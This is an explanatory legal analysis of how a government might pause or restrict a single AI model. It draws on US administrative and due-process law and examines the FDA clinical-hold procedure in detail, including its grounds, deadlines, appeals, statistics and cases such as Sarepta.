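# Legal procedures for pausing or restricting a specific AI model

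## What a pause on one AI model is, and what its rules must settle

A model-specific pause is a legal order that temporarily stops the development, release or use of one named AI model. A restriction is milder. It lets the model keep running but limits who may use it, for what, or under which safeguards. American officials have long had similar powers over drug trials, coal mines and foreign takeovers. How to use such powers on AI became an urgent question on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for every customer. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* faulted the government for acting without a binding framework or a clear process.

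A government that finds a model dangerous may need to act within hours. But an official with the power to act that fast can also use it to punish a company or extract favours from it. Much of the procedural detail in this area of law is meant to make such abuse harder while still letting the government act quickly.

### Pauses and their neighbours

A general moratorium stops a whole class of activity, such as all training that uses more than a certain amount of computing power. It costs far more than a pause on one model, but officials would find it harder to use against a company they dislike, because the company's competitors have to stop too.

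A fine leaves the model running, and courts can undo it almost completely. Under the federal mining law that the Supreme Court examined in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), a coal operator who contests a penalty pays the sum into escrow and gets it back with interest after winning. A developer that successfully challenges a pause cannot get back the weeks its product was off the market.

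A licensing system requires government approval before a model is released. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American courts might treat AI controls, describes "approval regulation", in which a developer must demonstrate safety before regulators let it go to market. This system is modelled on the certification of aircraft designs, the review of new drugs and the permits for building and running nuclear reactors. Agency inaction therefore blocks release, whereas without a licensing requirement a model stays in use unless the government finds grounds to restrict it and acts.

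Companies also hold models back voluntarily. Anthropic restricted the release of an earlier Mythos model in April 2026. The White House then briefly explored government review before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington research institute. A developer that withholds a model voluntarily can release it at any time, and there is no order for a court to review. A delay is harder to call voluntary when an official has privately asked for it.

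### What an order can stop, and what it cannot

An order can apply at several stages of a model's life. Mark and Scher treat three of them separately: training, the release of model weights, and access through an API, the interface by which customers' software sends requests to a model. Internal use is a fourth, since a developer's staff can work with a model long before any customer sees it. An order can also close access for some users only, for instance by country or profession. The choice of what to restrict should depend on the hazard. A ban on public release doesn't address the danger from a model used inside the company, and a finished model already on sale would stay available if the order only halted training.

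How well a pause or restriction works depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. A model is hosted if the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls. Every customer's request then passes through those machines, so the developer can refuse all requests or only those from certain accounts.

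Once a developer posts a model's weights for download, people it has never dealt with hold copies in many countries. A government can order the developer, and perhaps websites within its reach, to take the weights down, but it cannot recall the other copies. The people who hold them can also modify them, including by training out the safeguards. The same is true if the weights are stolen. If a model's weights are about to be published, a pause fully works only if it comes before release, when nobody yet has evidence from ordinary use. With a hosted model, the government can wait for that evidence because it can still pause the model later.

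American state legislators have mostly given up on requiring an off switch. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives, which was among the bill's most controversial provisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York.

### Seven questions for any procedure

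Pause procedures differ in many details, but a reader can compare them by asking the same seven questions of each.

1. Who decides? It may be an inspector, an agency head, a committee of departments or the President, and in American law the choice affects whether a court can review the decision at all.
2. On what trigger? The trigger is the finding or event that the law requires before anyone may issue an order. A vague one is quick to satisfy and easy to abuse.
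3. With what evidence, and who carries the burden of proof? Either the government must show danger or the company must show safety, and the company may or may not see the evidence.
4. How widely does the order reach? It might cover one version of a model, every version, a single capability or a single group of users.
5. How long does it last?
6. Who reviews it, and how soon? A reviewer inside the agency is usually faster than a judge, and less independent.
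7. How does it end? Some orders lapse unless the government renews them, while others stand until the government chooses to lift them, which gives officials much more leverage over the company.

### The American law behind an order

A statute is a law passed by Congress. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency writes using power a statute gave it. Agencies have no general authority to stop dangerous things, so an official who wants to pause a model must first find a statute that allows it.

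The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 sets default procedures for federal agencies and lets people harmed by an agency's action challenge it in court, but it gives a company few protections before the agency acts. *Administrative Practice and Procedure*, LSU Law's edited text of the Act, shows that an agency must hold a trial-like hearing only where another statute requires a decision on a hearing record. At that hearing, the agency normally carries the burden of proof as the proponent of the order. Even where another statute requires a hearing, the Act exempts military and foreign-affairs functions, and the government could well invoke that exemption for a model it regards as a security threat. Licence holders get more protection, because an agency must normally give them written notice and a chance to comply before suspending a licence, except in cases of wilful misconduct or where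 "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". This rule doesn't protect a developer that needed no permission to release its model, because it has no licence to suspend.

The stronger protection is court review after the agency acts. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code (2021), which contains the APA, a court must set aside an agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", exceeds the agency's statutory power, violates the Constitution or skips a required procedure. In "arbitrary and capricious" review, judges ask whether the agency's decision was reasonable and adequately explained, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025). They do not ask whether they would have paused the model themselves. An agency may therefore lose despite good evidence if it gives no explanation, and a careful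 explanation may be enough even when the evidence is thin.

Courts will usually review only final agency action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either fixes rights or obligations or has legal consequences. A formal order to switch off a model should easily qualify. A telephone call "suggesting" a delay probably would not. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have refused to review press releases and negotiating positions. The President is also not an "agency" under the Act. A government can therefore keep much of what it does away from judges by using informal pressure instead of orders.

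A lawsuit takes months, so a paused company will normally first ask the court for a stay, an order postponing the agency's action while the case goes on. The APA allows a stay to the extent necessary "to prevent irreparable injury". The company can often go straight to court. *Judicial Review of Agency Action*, a sourcebook from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), explains that an agency's own rule can require the company to use an internal appeal first only if the agency suspends the order in the meantime. Congress can also require an internal appeal by statute.

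Two other features of this law favour the government when a pause is short. If the agency withdraws the order, a judge may dismiss the case as moot because no live dispute remains. Courts are supposed to be wary of defendants who stop the challenged conduct only to avoid a ruling, but some appeals courts give government agencies more benefit of the doubt than private parties. The APA also does not allow money damages, so a developer that wins gets the pause lifted but cannot recover its lost revenue unless it can sue under another statute.

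### Acting first and hearing the company later

The Constitution sets minimum procedures that these statutes must meet. Developers could raise free-speech objections to a pause, but the Fifth Amendment governs timing. It forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property without due process of law, which ordinarily means some kind of hearing before the loss. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Lewis Powell set out three factors for deciding how much process is due, and when: the private interest at stake; the risk of error under the existing procedure and the probable value of further safeguards; and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

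Eldridge had drawn Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency reviewed his medical reports and his answers to a questionnaire, told him it believed his disability had ended, and invited a written reply. He disputed the finding, but the benefits stopped. He could have a full hearing only later, and the wait for a decision was more than a year. The Court accepted this because eligibility did not depend on poverty, a claimant who eventually won would receive back pay, and the decision depended on doctors' written reports, to which live testimony would add little. Justice William Brennan dissented, calling it speculative to assume that the harm would be limited. Eldridge's family had reportedly lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and parents and children were sleeping in one bed. The same objection applies to companies, since a temporary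 pause may cause permanent losses and a paused developer gets no back pay.

Eldridge had notice and a chance to answer in writing before the money stopped, but the coal operators in *Hodel* could be shut down without either. A 1977 statute required the Secretary of the Interior to close all or part of a surface mine immediately if a federal inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. One test of danger to health and safety under the statute was whether a rational person would refuse exposure to the hazard during the time needed to fix it. An operator could ask for temporary relief, which the Secretary had to grant or refuse within five days, and could then seek a full hearing and go to court. Under Title 30 of the U.S. Code, the order must be in writing, describe the violation and the remedy, and identify the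 part of the mine it covers. It expires after 30 days unless the government holds a public hearing at or near the site.

A federal trial judge in Virginia had blocked these closures. Reviewers had overturned three orders that inspectors issued against one company, and the company had lost a good deal of money. The judge wanted more objective criteria and a 24-hour deadline for answering requests for relief. The Supreme Court reversed on both points. It held that the criteria were specific enough and that the three overturned orders showed the review procedure worked. It kept the five-day deadline because nobody had shown that the agency could meet a shorter one.

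*Hodel* is the best precedent for an emergency pause on an AI model, but it is limited because the operators had attacked the statute as written, and none had proved harm from the five-day wait in a particular case. A deadline is also of little use if nothing happens when officials miss it. In January 1985, a trial court found in *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* that the Secretary had failed to answer a coal company within the five days and that further appeals inside the agency would be futile, according to ELR's summary. Less than three months later, according to ELR's summary of the appeal, the Fourth Circuit ruled that the recipient of a closure order must exhaust those agency appeals before going to court.

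The Court accepted a much longer wait in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). After a grand jury indicted the president of a small Iowa bank for making false statements to the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits, the FDIC suspended him without a prior hearing. The statute entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60. The Court unanimously held that even the full 90 days would usually be constitutional. It reasoned that the public had an important interest in maintaining confidence in banks, and that a rushed decision might go against the banker as easily as for him. Perhaps most significant to the Court, the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause to believe he had committed a felony, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless. An earlier version of the statute had offered no hearing before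 or after suspension. Congress added one in 1978, after a lower court found the omission unconstitutional.

The justices distinguished *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which a state had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. That suspension was far shorter than the banker's but still failed, because the trainer was as likely as not to serve all of it before the state had to prove its case.

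A developer would argue that its position is closer to the trainer's. Newer models can displace leading ones within months, so a 90-day pause might use up much of a model's commercial life before anyone tested the government's case. An agency relying on its own experiments, or on a tip, would also lack the support of a grand jury, though confirmation of the hazard by an outside laboratory could partly make up for that. The government would answer that public safety outweighs bank confidence, and that a company is not an individual losing a livelihood. The outcome may depend largely on whether the model is already on sale. Mark and Scher think due-process objections to a licensing system would be weak, but they advise regulators to spell out what entitlement a developer has and when it begins.

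No court decision settles how these principles apply to a frontier model, so the best available guide is how other pause powers work in practice. Two American procedures are especially useful. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can impose a clinical hold, which stops a drug trial on safety grounds. A drug trial resembles a new model in that it may be dangerous and its sponsor knows more about it than the regulator does. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a body of several government departments, reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. A deal can fail on evidence that the companies never see, and the same would probably be true of any order based on what a model could do in the hands of a foreign state.

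## The FDA clinical hold: grounds, deadlines and release

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the FDA an investigational new drug application, or IND. The application describes how the company makes the drug, what laboratory and animal tests have found, and how the proposed trial will work. Testing usually has three phases. In Phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. In Phase 2, they look for signs that the drug works, usually in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 includes several hundred to several thousand. One IND may cover several trials. The company or institution that takes responsibility for the trials is called the sponsor.

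Under 21 U.S.C. 355, published by GovInfo, a drug trial may begin without FDA approval 30 days after the government receives an investigational new drug application, unless the agency issues a clinical hold. A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. The regulations, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, make an exception for emergency research on patients who have not given informed consent. Those trials need the FDA's written permission.

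The default protects sponsors from a slow agency, and some of the 2026 proposals for AI models contain a similar one. Its drawback is that a reviewer who is still unsure on day 29 cannot take another week, so the safe choice is a hold.

The 30 days start only when the filing is complete, and preparing it can take far longer. The FDA is now trying to shorten preparation through a pilot programme. Wu (2026), in *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, reported its formal launch on September 15. Sponsors in the pilot can submit parts of an IND as they finish them and get comments on each, but the 30 days begin only with the last part, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*. The trial may still proceed by default after the 30 days unless the FDA imposes a hold.

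### The grounds for a hold

The statute specifies only one ground for a clinical hold, that the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the safety of the trial's participants. Officials must consider the investigators' qualifications, what is known about the drug, the trial's design, the disease being studied and the participants' health. The statute also lets the FDA add grounds by regulation and preserves those it had adopted before November 21, 1997.

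Under the regulations, the FDA may hold a Phase 1 trial if it finds any one of the following:

- Participants face, or would face, "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
- The investigators named in the IND lack the training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
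- The IND lacks enough of the required information to assess the risks to participants.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the sponsor shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. The rule has several exceptions, such as for a trial that only makes sense in one sex.

All five grounds also apply to Phases 2 and 3, where the FDA can also impose a hold if the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Companies objected to this ground when the agency wrote the rule in 1987. Some argued that the FDA should not stop a trial merely because it thought the science was poor. The agency replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that such a hold spares people the risks of a study that could never support approval. It added that the word "clearly"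 "intentionally places a substantial burden on FDA". It left the design of Phase 1 trials to sponsors to avoid impeding early-stage innovation.

The rule is much looser for trials that are not "adequate and well-controlled", the standard that studies must meet to support approval. The FDA may hold such a trial because it draws patients away from a better one, because good studies strongly suggest that the drug doesn't work, or because the Commissioner, the head of the FDA, determines that the trial is not in the public interest. The public-interest ground would be the most useful to an official looking for a pretext. It does not apply to well-controlled trials, but its wording seems to cover many early ones.

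### Proof of danger and gaps in the evidence

Most arguments over a hold will be about either the risk to participants or a lack of information, and the FDA needs different evidence for each. *Clinical Hold Decision*, a page from an archived FDA handbook, covers both, saying that the agency uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a trial can proceed without unreasonable risk.

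To order a hold on safety grounds, FDA officials need a reason to think the drug will hurt people, such as organ damage in animals or an injury in an earlier trial. They must also judge the danger unreasonable in context. A side effect that would rule out a drug for healthy volunteers may be acceptable in patients who will otherwise die. The statute requires the FDA to identify the specific information on which it based the hold.

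The FDA can impose a hold for insufficient information without evidence of harm, and the drug may turn out to be safe. Officials only have to identify a gap in what the sponsor filed, and the sponsor has to fill it, perhaps by running a new experiment. The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists examples of holds based on risk and holds based on missing information. A drug may be held because its impurities point to a possible health hazard, or because the sponsor has not described its impurities well enough for officials to assess the hazard.

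Once a hold is in place, the burden of proof shifts from the FDA to the sponsor. Whatever the original ground, the trial resumes only when the sponsor corrects the deficiency or otherwise satisfies the agency, and the statute requires a request for release to contain enough information to support it. In October 2026, for example, The Biotech Times' *Aardvark Therapeutics wins FDA lift of ARD-101 clinical hold* (2026) reported that the agency had lifted its hold on a drug for Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic disorder, after cardiac safety studies found no events at therapeutic doses.

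Officials could nearly always use the missing-information ground against a new AI model, because no developer can test everything it might do. FDA regulations partly limit this discretion for drugs by setting out what an IND must contain and relating the amount of detail to the drug's novelty, its known or suspected risks, earlier research and the phase of testing. If a law let officials pause a model for "insufficient information" without such a list, developers would not know how much information was enough.

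### From the first call to the written reasons

The agency has a deadline for some steps and none for others.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Review a new IND | FDA | 30 days, after which the trial may start |
| Try to settle the problem before a hold | FDA and sponsor | None |
| Issue the hold | FDA | None; possible at any time |
| Explain the hold in writing | FDA | 30 days from the hold |
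| Send a complete response | Sponsor | None |
| Lift or keep the hold | FDA | 30 calendar days from the request and complete response |
| Answer an internal appeal | FDA | Target of 30 calendar days |
| Total length of the hold | | None |

When the FDA sees a possible reason for a hold, it must first try to resolve the matter with the sponsor, unless patients face "immediate and serious risk". The rule sets no minimum for this effort. In 1987 one commenter pointed out that it could mean anything from a casual telephone call to a formal meeting, and asked for 48 hours' notice of a safety hold and longer notice of any other hold. Another wanted the FDA to delay holds that did not concern participants' safety and rights until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a hearing.

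The FDA rejected both ideas. It said its reviewers had only 30 days to examine a new trial, and sponsors could later make significant changes to the trial's direction or scope without advance notice. It also said the amount of warning it could give would depend on how imminent the danger was and which officials and company staff were available. This argument is fair for urgent cases but less convincing for a badly designed trial that has not yet enrolled anyone, where a two-day delay would put nobody at risk.

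The FDA can order a clinical hold by telephone. The director of the FDA division responsible for the drug, or someone acting for the director, must say which trials the hold covers and briefly explain why. If a trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, the sponsor must stop enrolling people and take existing participants off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety, because stopping abruptly can be dangerous. A pause on an AI model might need a similar exception for a hospital or power company that relies on it.

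Under the same regulation, FDA officials may comment on a trial at any time, orally or in writing, but unless a hold order accompanies the comment, it is "solely advisory" and the sponsor need not change anything. A company that receives a worrying call can therefore ask whether it is a hold, and if it is not, the trial may lawfully continue. This prevents officials from stopping a trial and later describing the call as a suggestion. The protection is limited, since the same officials can impose a hold the next day and the company will eventually need the agency's approval to sell its drug.

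The FDA must send the sponsor a written explanation as soon as possible, and within 30 days of imposing the hold. It first proposed 15 days but decided it might need longer to write a complete explanation. A sponsor may therefore spend a month knowing only roughly what it has to fix. If the explanation is late, the regulation sets no penalty and the hold stays in effect.

### Complete and partial holds

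The FDA may designate a hold as complete or partial. A complete hold stops all clinical work under an IND. A partial hold stops some of it, such as one trial or doses above a certain level. When a commenter asked whether one unqualified investigator could halt a study with six investigators, the agency answered in 1987 that the order would ordinarily cover only that investigator's part.

A partial hold can still do serious commercial damage. *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven's epilepsy drug* (Alvarado, 2026) describes one that halted a study of the drug opakalim. Some analysts believed Biohaven needed the study to support a potential approval. The value of a partial hold depends on whether officials can separate the dangerous use from the rest. This is easy when the problem is a high dose or a single clinic, and much harder when it is a contaminant in every batch.

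### The sponsor's response and the 30-day reply

To end a hold, the sponsor asks the FDA in writing to lift it and sends a complete response, which addresses every issue the FDA raised. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to lift or maintain the hold and give its reasons in writing. Congress added this deadline in 1997, and the FDA wrote it into its regulations in 1998.

The deadline has two weaknesses. First, it runs only from a complete response, so a sponsor that answers four objections out of five does not trigger it, and an official who finds the response incomplete can avoid a decision on the merits. Second, the hold continues even if the FDA misses the deadline, because the regulation forbids the sponsor to restart the trial until the agency tells it that the hold is over. By contrast, if the FDA misses the first 30-day deadline, for a new IND, the trial may begin.

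In a hypothetical case, the FDA receives an IND on June 1, 2026, so the trial may start on July 1. On June 30, the division director telephones the sponsor and imposes a hold because the animal data do not support the planned dose. The FDA's letter is due by July 30 and arrives that day. The sponsor runs another animal study and sends a complete response on November 2. The agency must answer by December 2. It lifts the hold that day, and the trial may begin.

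The hold has lasted 155 days. The FDA took 60 of them to send its letter and its reply, and the sponsor's study took the other 95. If the director's call had made the problem clear enough, the sponsor could have started work in July without waiting for the letter. If the FDA had found the new data unconvincing, it could have kept the hold in place, and the sponsor would have needed to respond again and perhaps run another study. The rules limit how long each reply should take, but they don't limit the number of rounds.

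### Inactive status and termination

If every trial under an IND stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the IND inactive. It must first notify the sponsor, which has 30 days to object. Commenters in 1987 wanted to exempt any IND whose sponsor was still contesting the hold. The agency refused, saying it needed to "clear the books", but accepted that a continuing dispute might be a good reason to keep an IND active. A sponsor that wants to resume work under an inactive IND files a new plan, and the 30-day default applies again.

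Termination is more drastic. The sponsor must end all its trials under the IND and recall or dispose of the unused drug. The grounds include those for a safety hold, as well as misconduct such as false statements in the filing or a failure to report serious side effects. The FDA may also terminate an IND that has been inactive for five years. It normally proposes termination in writing and gives the sponsor 30 days to reply. If the FDA rejects the reply, the sponsor has 10 days to request a hearing before the agency.

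If a trial presents "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals", the director of the FDA's drug centre or biologics centre must terminate the IND at once by written notice. The hearing normally comes before termination, but in this case it comes afterwards and concerns whether to reinstate the IND.

A sponsor has a right to a hearing if the FDA ends its IND, but not if the FDA puts its trials on hold, even for years. The difference makes sense for a hold of a few weeks. After a year or two, however, a hold may affect a small company much as termination would, and the agency has had ample time to arrange a hearing. A model-specific pause that copied the clinical hold would need some point at which the developer gains a right to a hearing.

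### Appeals inside the agency

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask the division to reconsider. It can take procedural complaints, such as an unanswered inquiry, to an ombudsman, an official who investigates and tries to settle them. For scientific disputes, it can request a meeting, bring its own consultants and suggest that the FDA consult outside experts, though the agency decides whether to invite any. The FDA tried a more formal appeals process in the 1980s but dropped it, partly because in more than a year sponsors had rarely used it successfully.

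Congress told the FDA in 1997 to make sure it had adequate procedures for scientific disputes, and in 2000 the agency issued guidance on formal dispute resolution. The current version, *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), covers both full and partial holds. The sponsor must first ask the division to reconsider. It can then appeal to the next level of management and, if it loses there, to the level above. The final step is the Commissioner's office, according to Pelham's report on an earlier draft, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance Clarifying Dispute Resolution Above Divisional Level*.

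The FDA aims to reply to each appeal within 30 calendar days. This target comes from agreements under which drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews and the agency accepts performance goals in return. *Industry Conflicts With FDA*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, put the goal at 90% of appeals answered on time. A request for clarification can extend the period. The guidance creates no enforceable rights, so it gives a sponsor no remedy if the FDA replies late.

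A sponsor that appeals for reconsideration of a hold may not submit new data or analyses, which belong in a complete response. An appeal is for a sponsor that thinks the division misjudged the evidence it already had or handled the matter badly, for example by failing to communicate properly when it imposed the hold.

Few appeals succeed. RAPS reported that the FDA granted five and denied 55 between fiscal years 2011 and 2014. Those figures include disputes of every kind, not only holds, and companies may have settled their strongest cases earlier. Still, every official who can overrule the division works for the FDA, so a sponsor that wants an independent decision has to go to court. The hold stays in force while the FDA decides the appeal.

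### What a court would require

The drug statute lets a company appeal directly to a federal court of appeals when the FDA refuses or withdraws approval to sell a drug, but not when it imposes a clinical hold. A sponsor challenging a hold would therefore normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and would have to show that the hold is final agency action.

A hold clearly has legal consequences, because it bars the sponsor from giving anyone the drug in the trials it covers. The *Bennett* test also requires that the agency has finished deciding, and whether it has depends on when the sponsor sues. If the sponsor sues on the day of the telephone call, government lawyers could argue that the FDA has not yet written down its reasons and will reconsider once it has a complete response. That argument becomes much weaker once the agency has received such a response and refused in writing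 to lift the hold. A failed appeal to senior officials would weaken it further.

The sponsor may not have to try that appeal before suing. Under the hold regulation, it "may" request reconsideration, and the statute's provisions on holds do not make an internal appeal a condition of suing. An agency can normally require an appeal by its own rule only if it suspends its decision in the meantime, and the FDA declined in 1987 to do that for holds. But a judge could effectively require the appeal by finding that a hold is not final until senior officials have considered it. In its guidance, the FDA also asks sponsors not to pursue an appeal and a lawsuit at the same time, so a sponsor that sues before its appeal is decided may have to put the appeal aside.

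If a court hears the case, the sponsor is unlikely to win when the hold rests on missing information, since the judge may ask why it doesn't supply the information. It has a better chance if the FDA never identified a specific risk or ignored data it already had. The FDA's written explanation would be the main evidence on either point, but the agency has up to 30 days to produce it, so a sponsor that sues in the first week may have only a brief telephone explanation to challenge.

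## Clinical holds in practice: frequency, length and disputed uses

The FDA lets most new drug trials start on time. In fiscal year 2013 its drug centre received 1,410 first-time investigational new drug applications (INDs) and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold during the 30-day review. FDA staff later read the hold letters and found that the agency had objected to the plan for treating patients in 67 cases, to the quality of the product in 60 and to the animal studies in 39. It often had more than one objection.

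Few of these objections concerned a danger already seen in people. In 62 of the 67 cases, the sponsor's plan lacked adequate safeguards, such as rules for recording side effects or for deciding when to stop giving the drug. The most common product-quality problem was a missing certificate of analysis, the laboratory document that shows what a batch contains. Seven sponsors had left out all or large parts of the manufacturing section. Most holds on new trials therefore seem to result from gaps in the filing.

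Release took longer than the FDA's 30-day deadlines might suggest. Within a year, 64 of the 125 INDs had come off hold, after a median of 111 days. The other 61 were still on hold or had been withdrawn by their sponsors. The median excludes these 61, and counting each as a wait of more than a year would probably raise it to most of a year. FDA staff stopped following the INDs after a year, so nobody knows what share never got released. The staff also left out holds on trials already under way.

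Hold rates differ a good deal by product and year. The table compares the 2013 figure with figures from three other sources. Awesome Capital's *Is FDA Pressing Pause on More Cancer* (2024) describes an FDA analysis of cancer drugs, *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* counts plant-based drugs, and RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) gives figures for the FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and cell and gene therapies.

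| INDs | Period | Share put on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Drug centre, first-time INDs | Fiscal 2013 | 8.9% |
| Cancer drugs | 2014–2017 | 8% (75 of 956) |
| Plant-based drugs | Up to 2020 | About 25%, including withdrawals |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2021 | 26% |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2022 | 22% |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2023 | 13% |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2024, to the third quarter | 8.4% |

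Christopher Joneckis, an official at the biologics centre, attributed its falling rate of clinical holds to earlier meetings with sponsors, new internal procedures for imposing holds and better staff training. If he is right, the centre had been stopping some trials over problems that earlier meetings could have resolved. Two leading members of a House health subcommittee, Brett Guthrie and Anna Eshoo, had complained of much the same thing in March 2023, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). Peter Marks, then the centre's director, instead attributed the holds to inexperienced sponsors, incomplete filings and his reviewers' workload.

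Kweder and Hilscher (2024), in *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies*, also stressed workload, warning that a reviewer who has no time to settle a question with the sponsor may default to a hold. Both consult for drug companies, and Kweder spent years as a senior FDA official. They added that the centre had struggled to fill 132 new posts because biotechnology companies pay more. Marc Scheineson, a lawyer and former FDA associate commissioner, was harsher, telling Pink Sheet that questions may start on the 29th day and that, after several rounds of them, some trials never come off hold. An AI agency with a short deadline and too few qualified testers could easily default to holds too.

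The total number of holds is less certain. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023), the Wall Street Journal used records obtained partly under the Freedom of Information Act and counted an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 in the previous five years, and 747 in 2022 up to mid-December. Pink Sheet, which also requested official data, found only 380 holds at the drug centre in fiscal 2022 and 115 at the biologics centre in calendar 2022. Different ways of counting may explain the gap. On the Journal's figures, holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while trial applications rose by 43%, so growth in research explains much, but not all, of the increase.

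### What outsiders can see

FDA rules bar officials from disclosing confidential commercial information in an IND, and normally from acknowledging that an IND exists unless its sponsor has made it public. Outside researchers therefore rely mostly on company announcements. Harish Venkatesh and Eunkoo Pacifici of the University of Southern California found 94 holds between January 2020 and January 2024. They acknowledged that only publicly traded companies have to tell shareholders about a hold, CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024) reported. By Pink Sheet's count, the FDA imposed about five times that number in 2022 alone.

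The missing holds probably differ from the announced ones. Universities and other research sponsors, which have no shareholders to inform, filed about half of the drug centre's new INDs in 2013. Kweder and Hilscher cite an estimate that cell and gene therapies accounted for 40% of all holds but only 2% of registered trials. In Pink Sheet's official data for 2022, these therapies accounted for 70 of 495 holds, or 14%. That is still far above their share of trials, but outside studies appear to overstate their share of holds.

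With that caution, the announced holds give some idea of how long public holds last. Of 33 holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022, the FDA had formally lifted about 80% by the end of the study, after an average of 6.2 months. A few lasted more than 19 months. Manufacturing problems took longest to fix, averaging 8.4 months, compared with four to six months for other problems. One sponsor abandoned its trial over safety before the FDA lifted the hold, and three more trials ended soon after their holds were lifted. Venkatesh and Pacifici also found an average of 6.2 months. They traced 48 of their 94 holds to clinical data, 27 to manufacturing and 19 to laboratory and animal work.

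Injuries and deaths were the most common trigger for the 33 announced holds, while gaps in the filing were the main trigger in the FDA's own 2013 sample. Timing explains part of the difference, because nobody had yet taken the drug in the trials that the FDA stopped at the outset.

Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat competing companies alike. The public might never learn that the government had stopped an unreleased AI model, though it would notice at once if a popular one went offline.

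### The halt on sending cells abroad

Some new therapies require a laboratory to take a patient's cells, alter their genes and return them for infusion. On June 18, 2025, the FDA announced that it was halting new trials that sent Americans' cells to China and other "hostile countries" for this work. It said that some trials had failed to tell participants their cells would go abroad, and that foreign governments might misuse the genetic data.

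The announcement also criticized the Biden administration. A Justice Department rule restricted transfers of sensitive data to certain countries but exempted biological samples from FDA-regulated trials. Marty Makary, the FDA's Commissioner, accused the Biden administration, which had approved the exemption, of turning a blind eye. To proceed, new trials would have to show transparency, ethical consent and "domestic handling of sensitive biological materials".

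Consent is a proper concern for a drug regulator, and the FDA could have addressed it by requiring sponsors to tell participants where their cells were going. But the demand for domestic handling applies even to patients who know about the transfer and agree to it. The agency also did not allege that foreign laboratories had returned dangerous cells. The consent problem may well have been real, but a requirement this broad makes sense only as national-security policy. None of the regulatory grounds for a clinical hold mentions data security or foreign adversaries, and the announcement did not refer to clinical holds.

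Sponsors had few details. Fierce Biotech's *FDA blocks new clinical trials that ship cells from US to China* noted that the FDA gave no examples of the conduct it alleged. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Targets Gene Editing Clinical Trials in China and other “Hostile Countries”* (2025), called the press release "somewhat ambiguous" and reported that the FDA went further in a podcast, saying it would not approve therapies made this way. Another firm, Faegre Drinker, wrote in *FDA Joins the Data Security Program Conversation* that it could not tell whether the promised review had begun.

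The halt covered every company that used such laboratories, so it would have been a clumsy way to punish one of them. It is better evidence of the danger that an agency will use a safety power to pursue a policy it could not easily adopt on that power's stated grounds. The FDA used a press release to withdraw, in practice, an exemption that another department had written into a formal rule.

### Sarepta: an order and a request on the same day

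Sarepta Therapeutics makes Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. The FDA put the therapy on a formal clinical hold in June 2018 and lifted it two months later, Pink Sheet reported. The agency granted Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023. By the summer of 2025, two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it. A man had also died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy.

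On July 18, 2025, the FDA put Sarepta's limb-girdle muscular dystrophy trials on clinical hold, which the company had to obey. The same day, it asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, but that request had no legal force. Elevidys was an approved product, so a trial hold could not stop its sale, and the FDA had neither suspended its licence nor ordered a recall. Sarepta had already stopped supplying patients who could not walk, and it refused to stop supplying the others.

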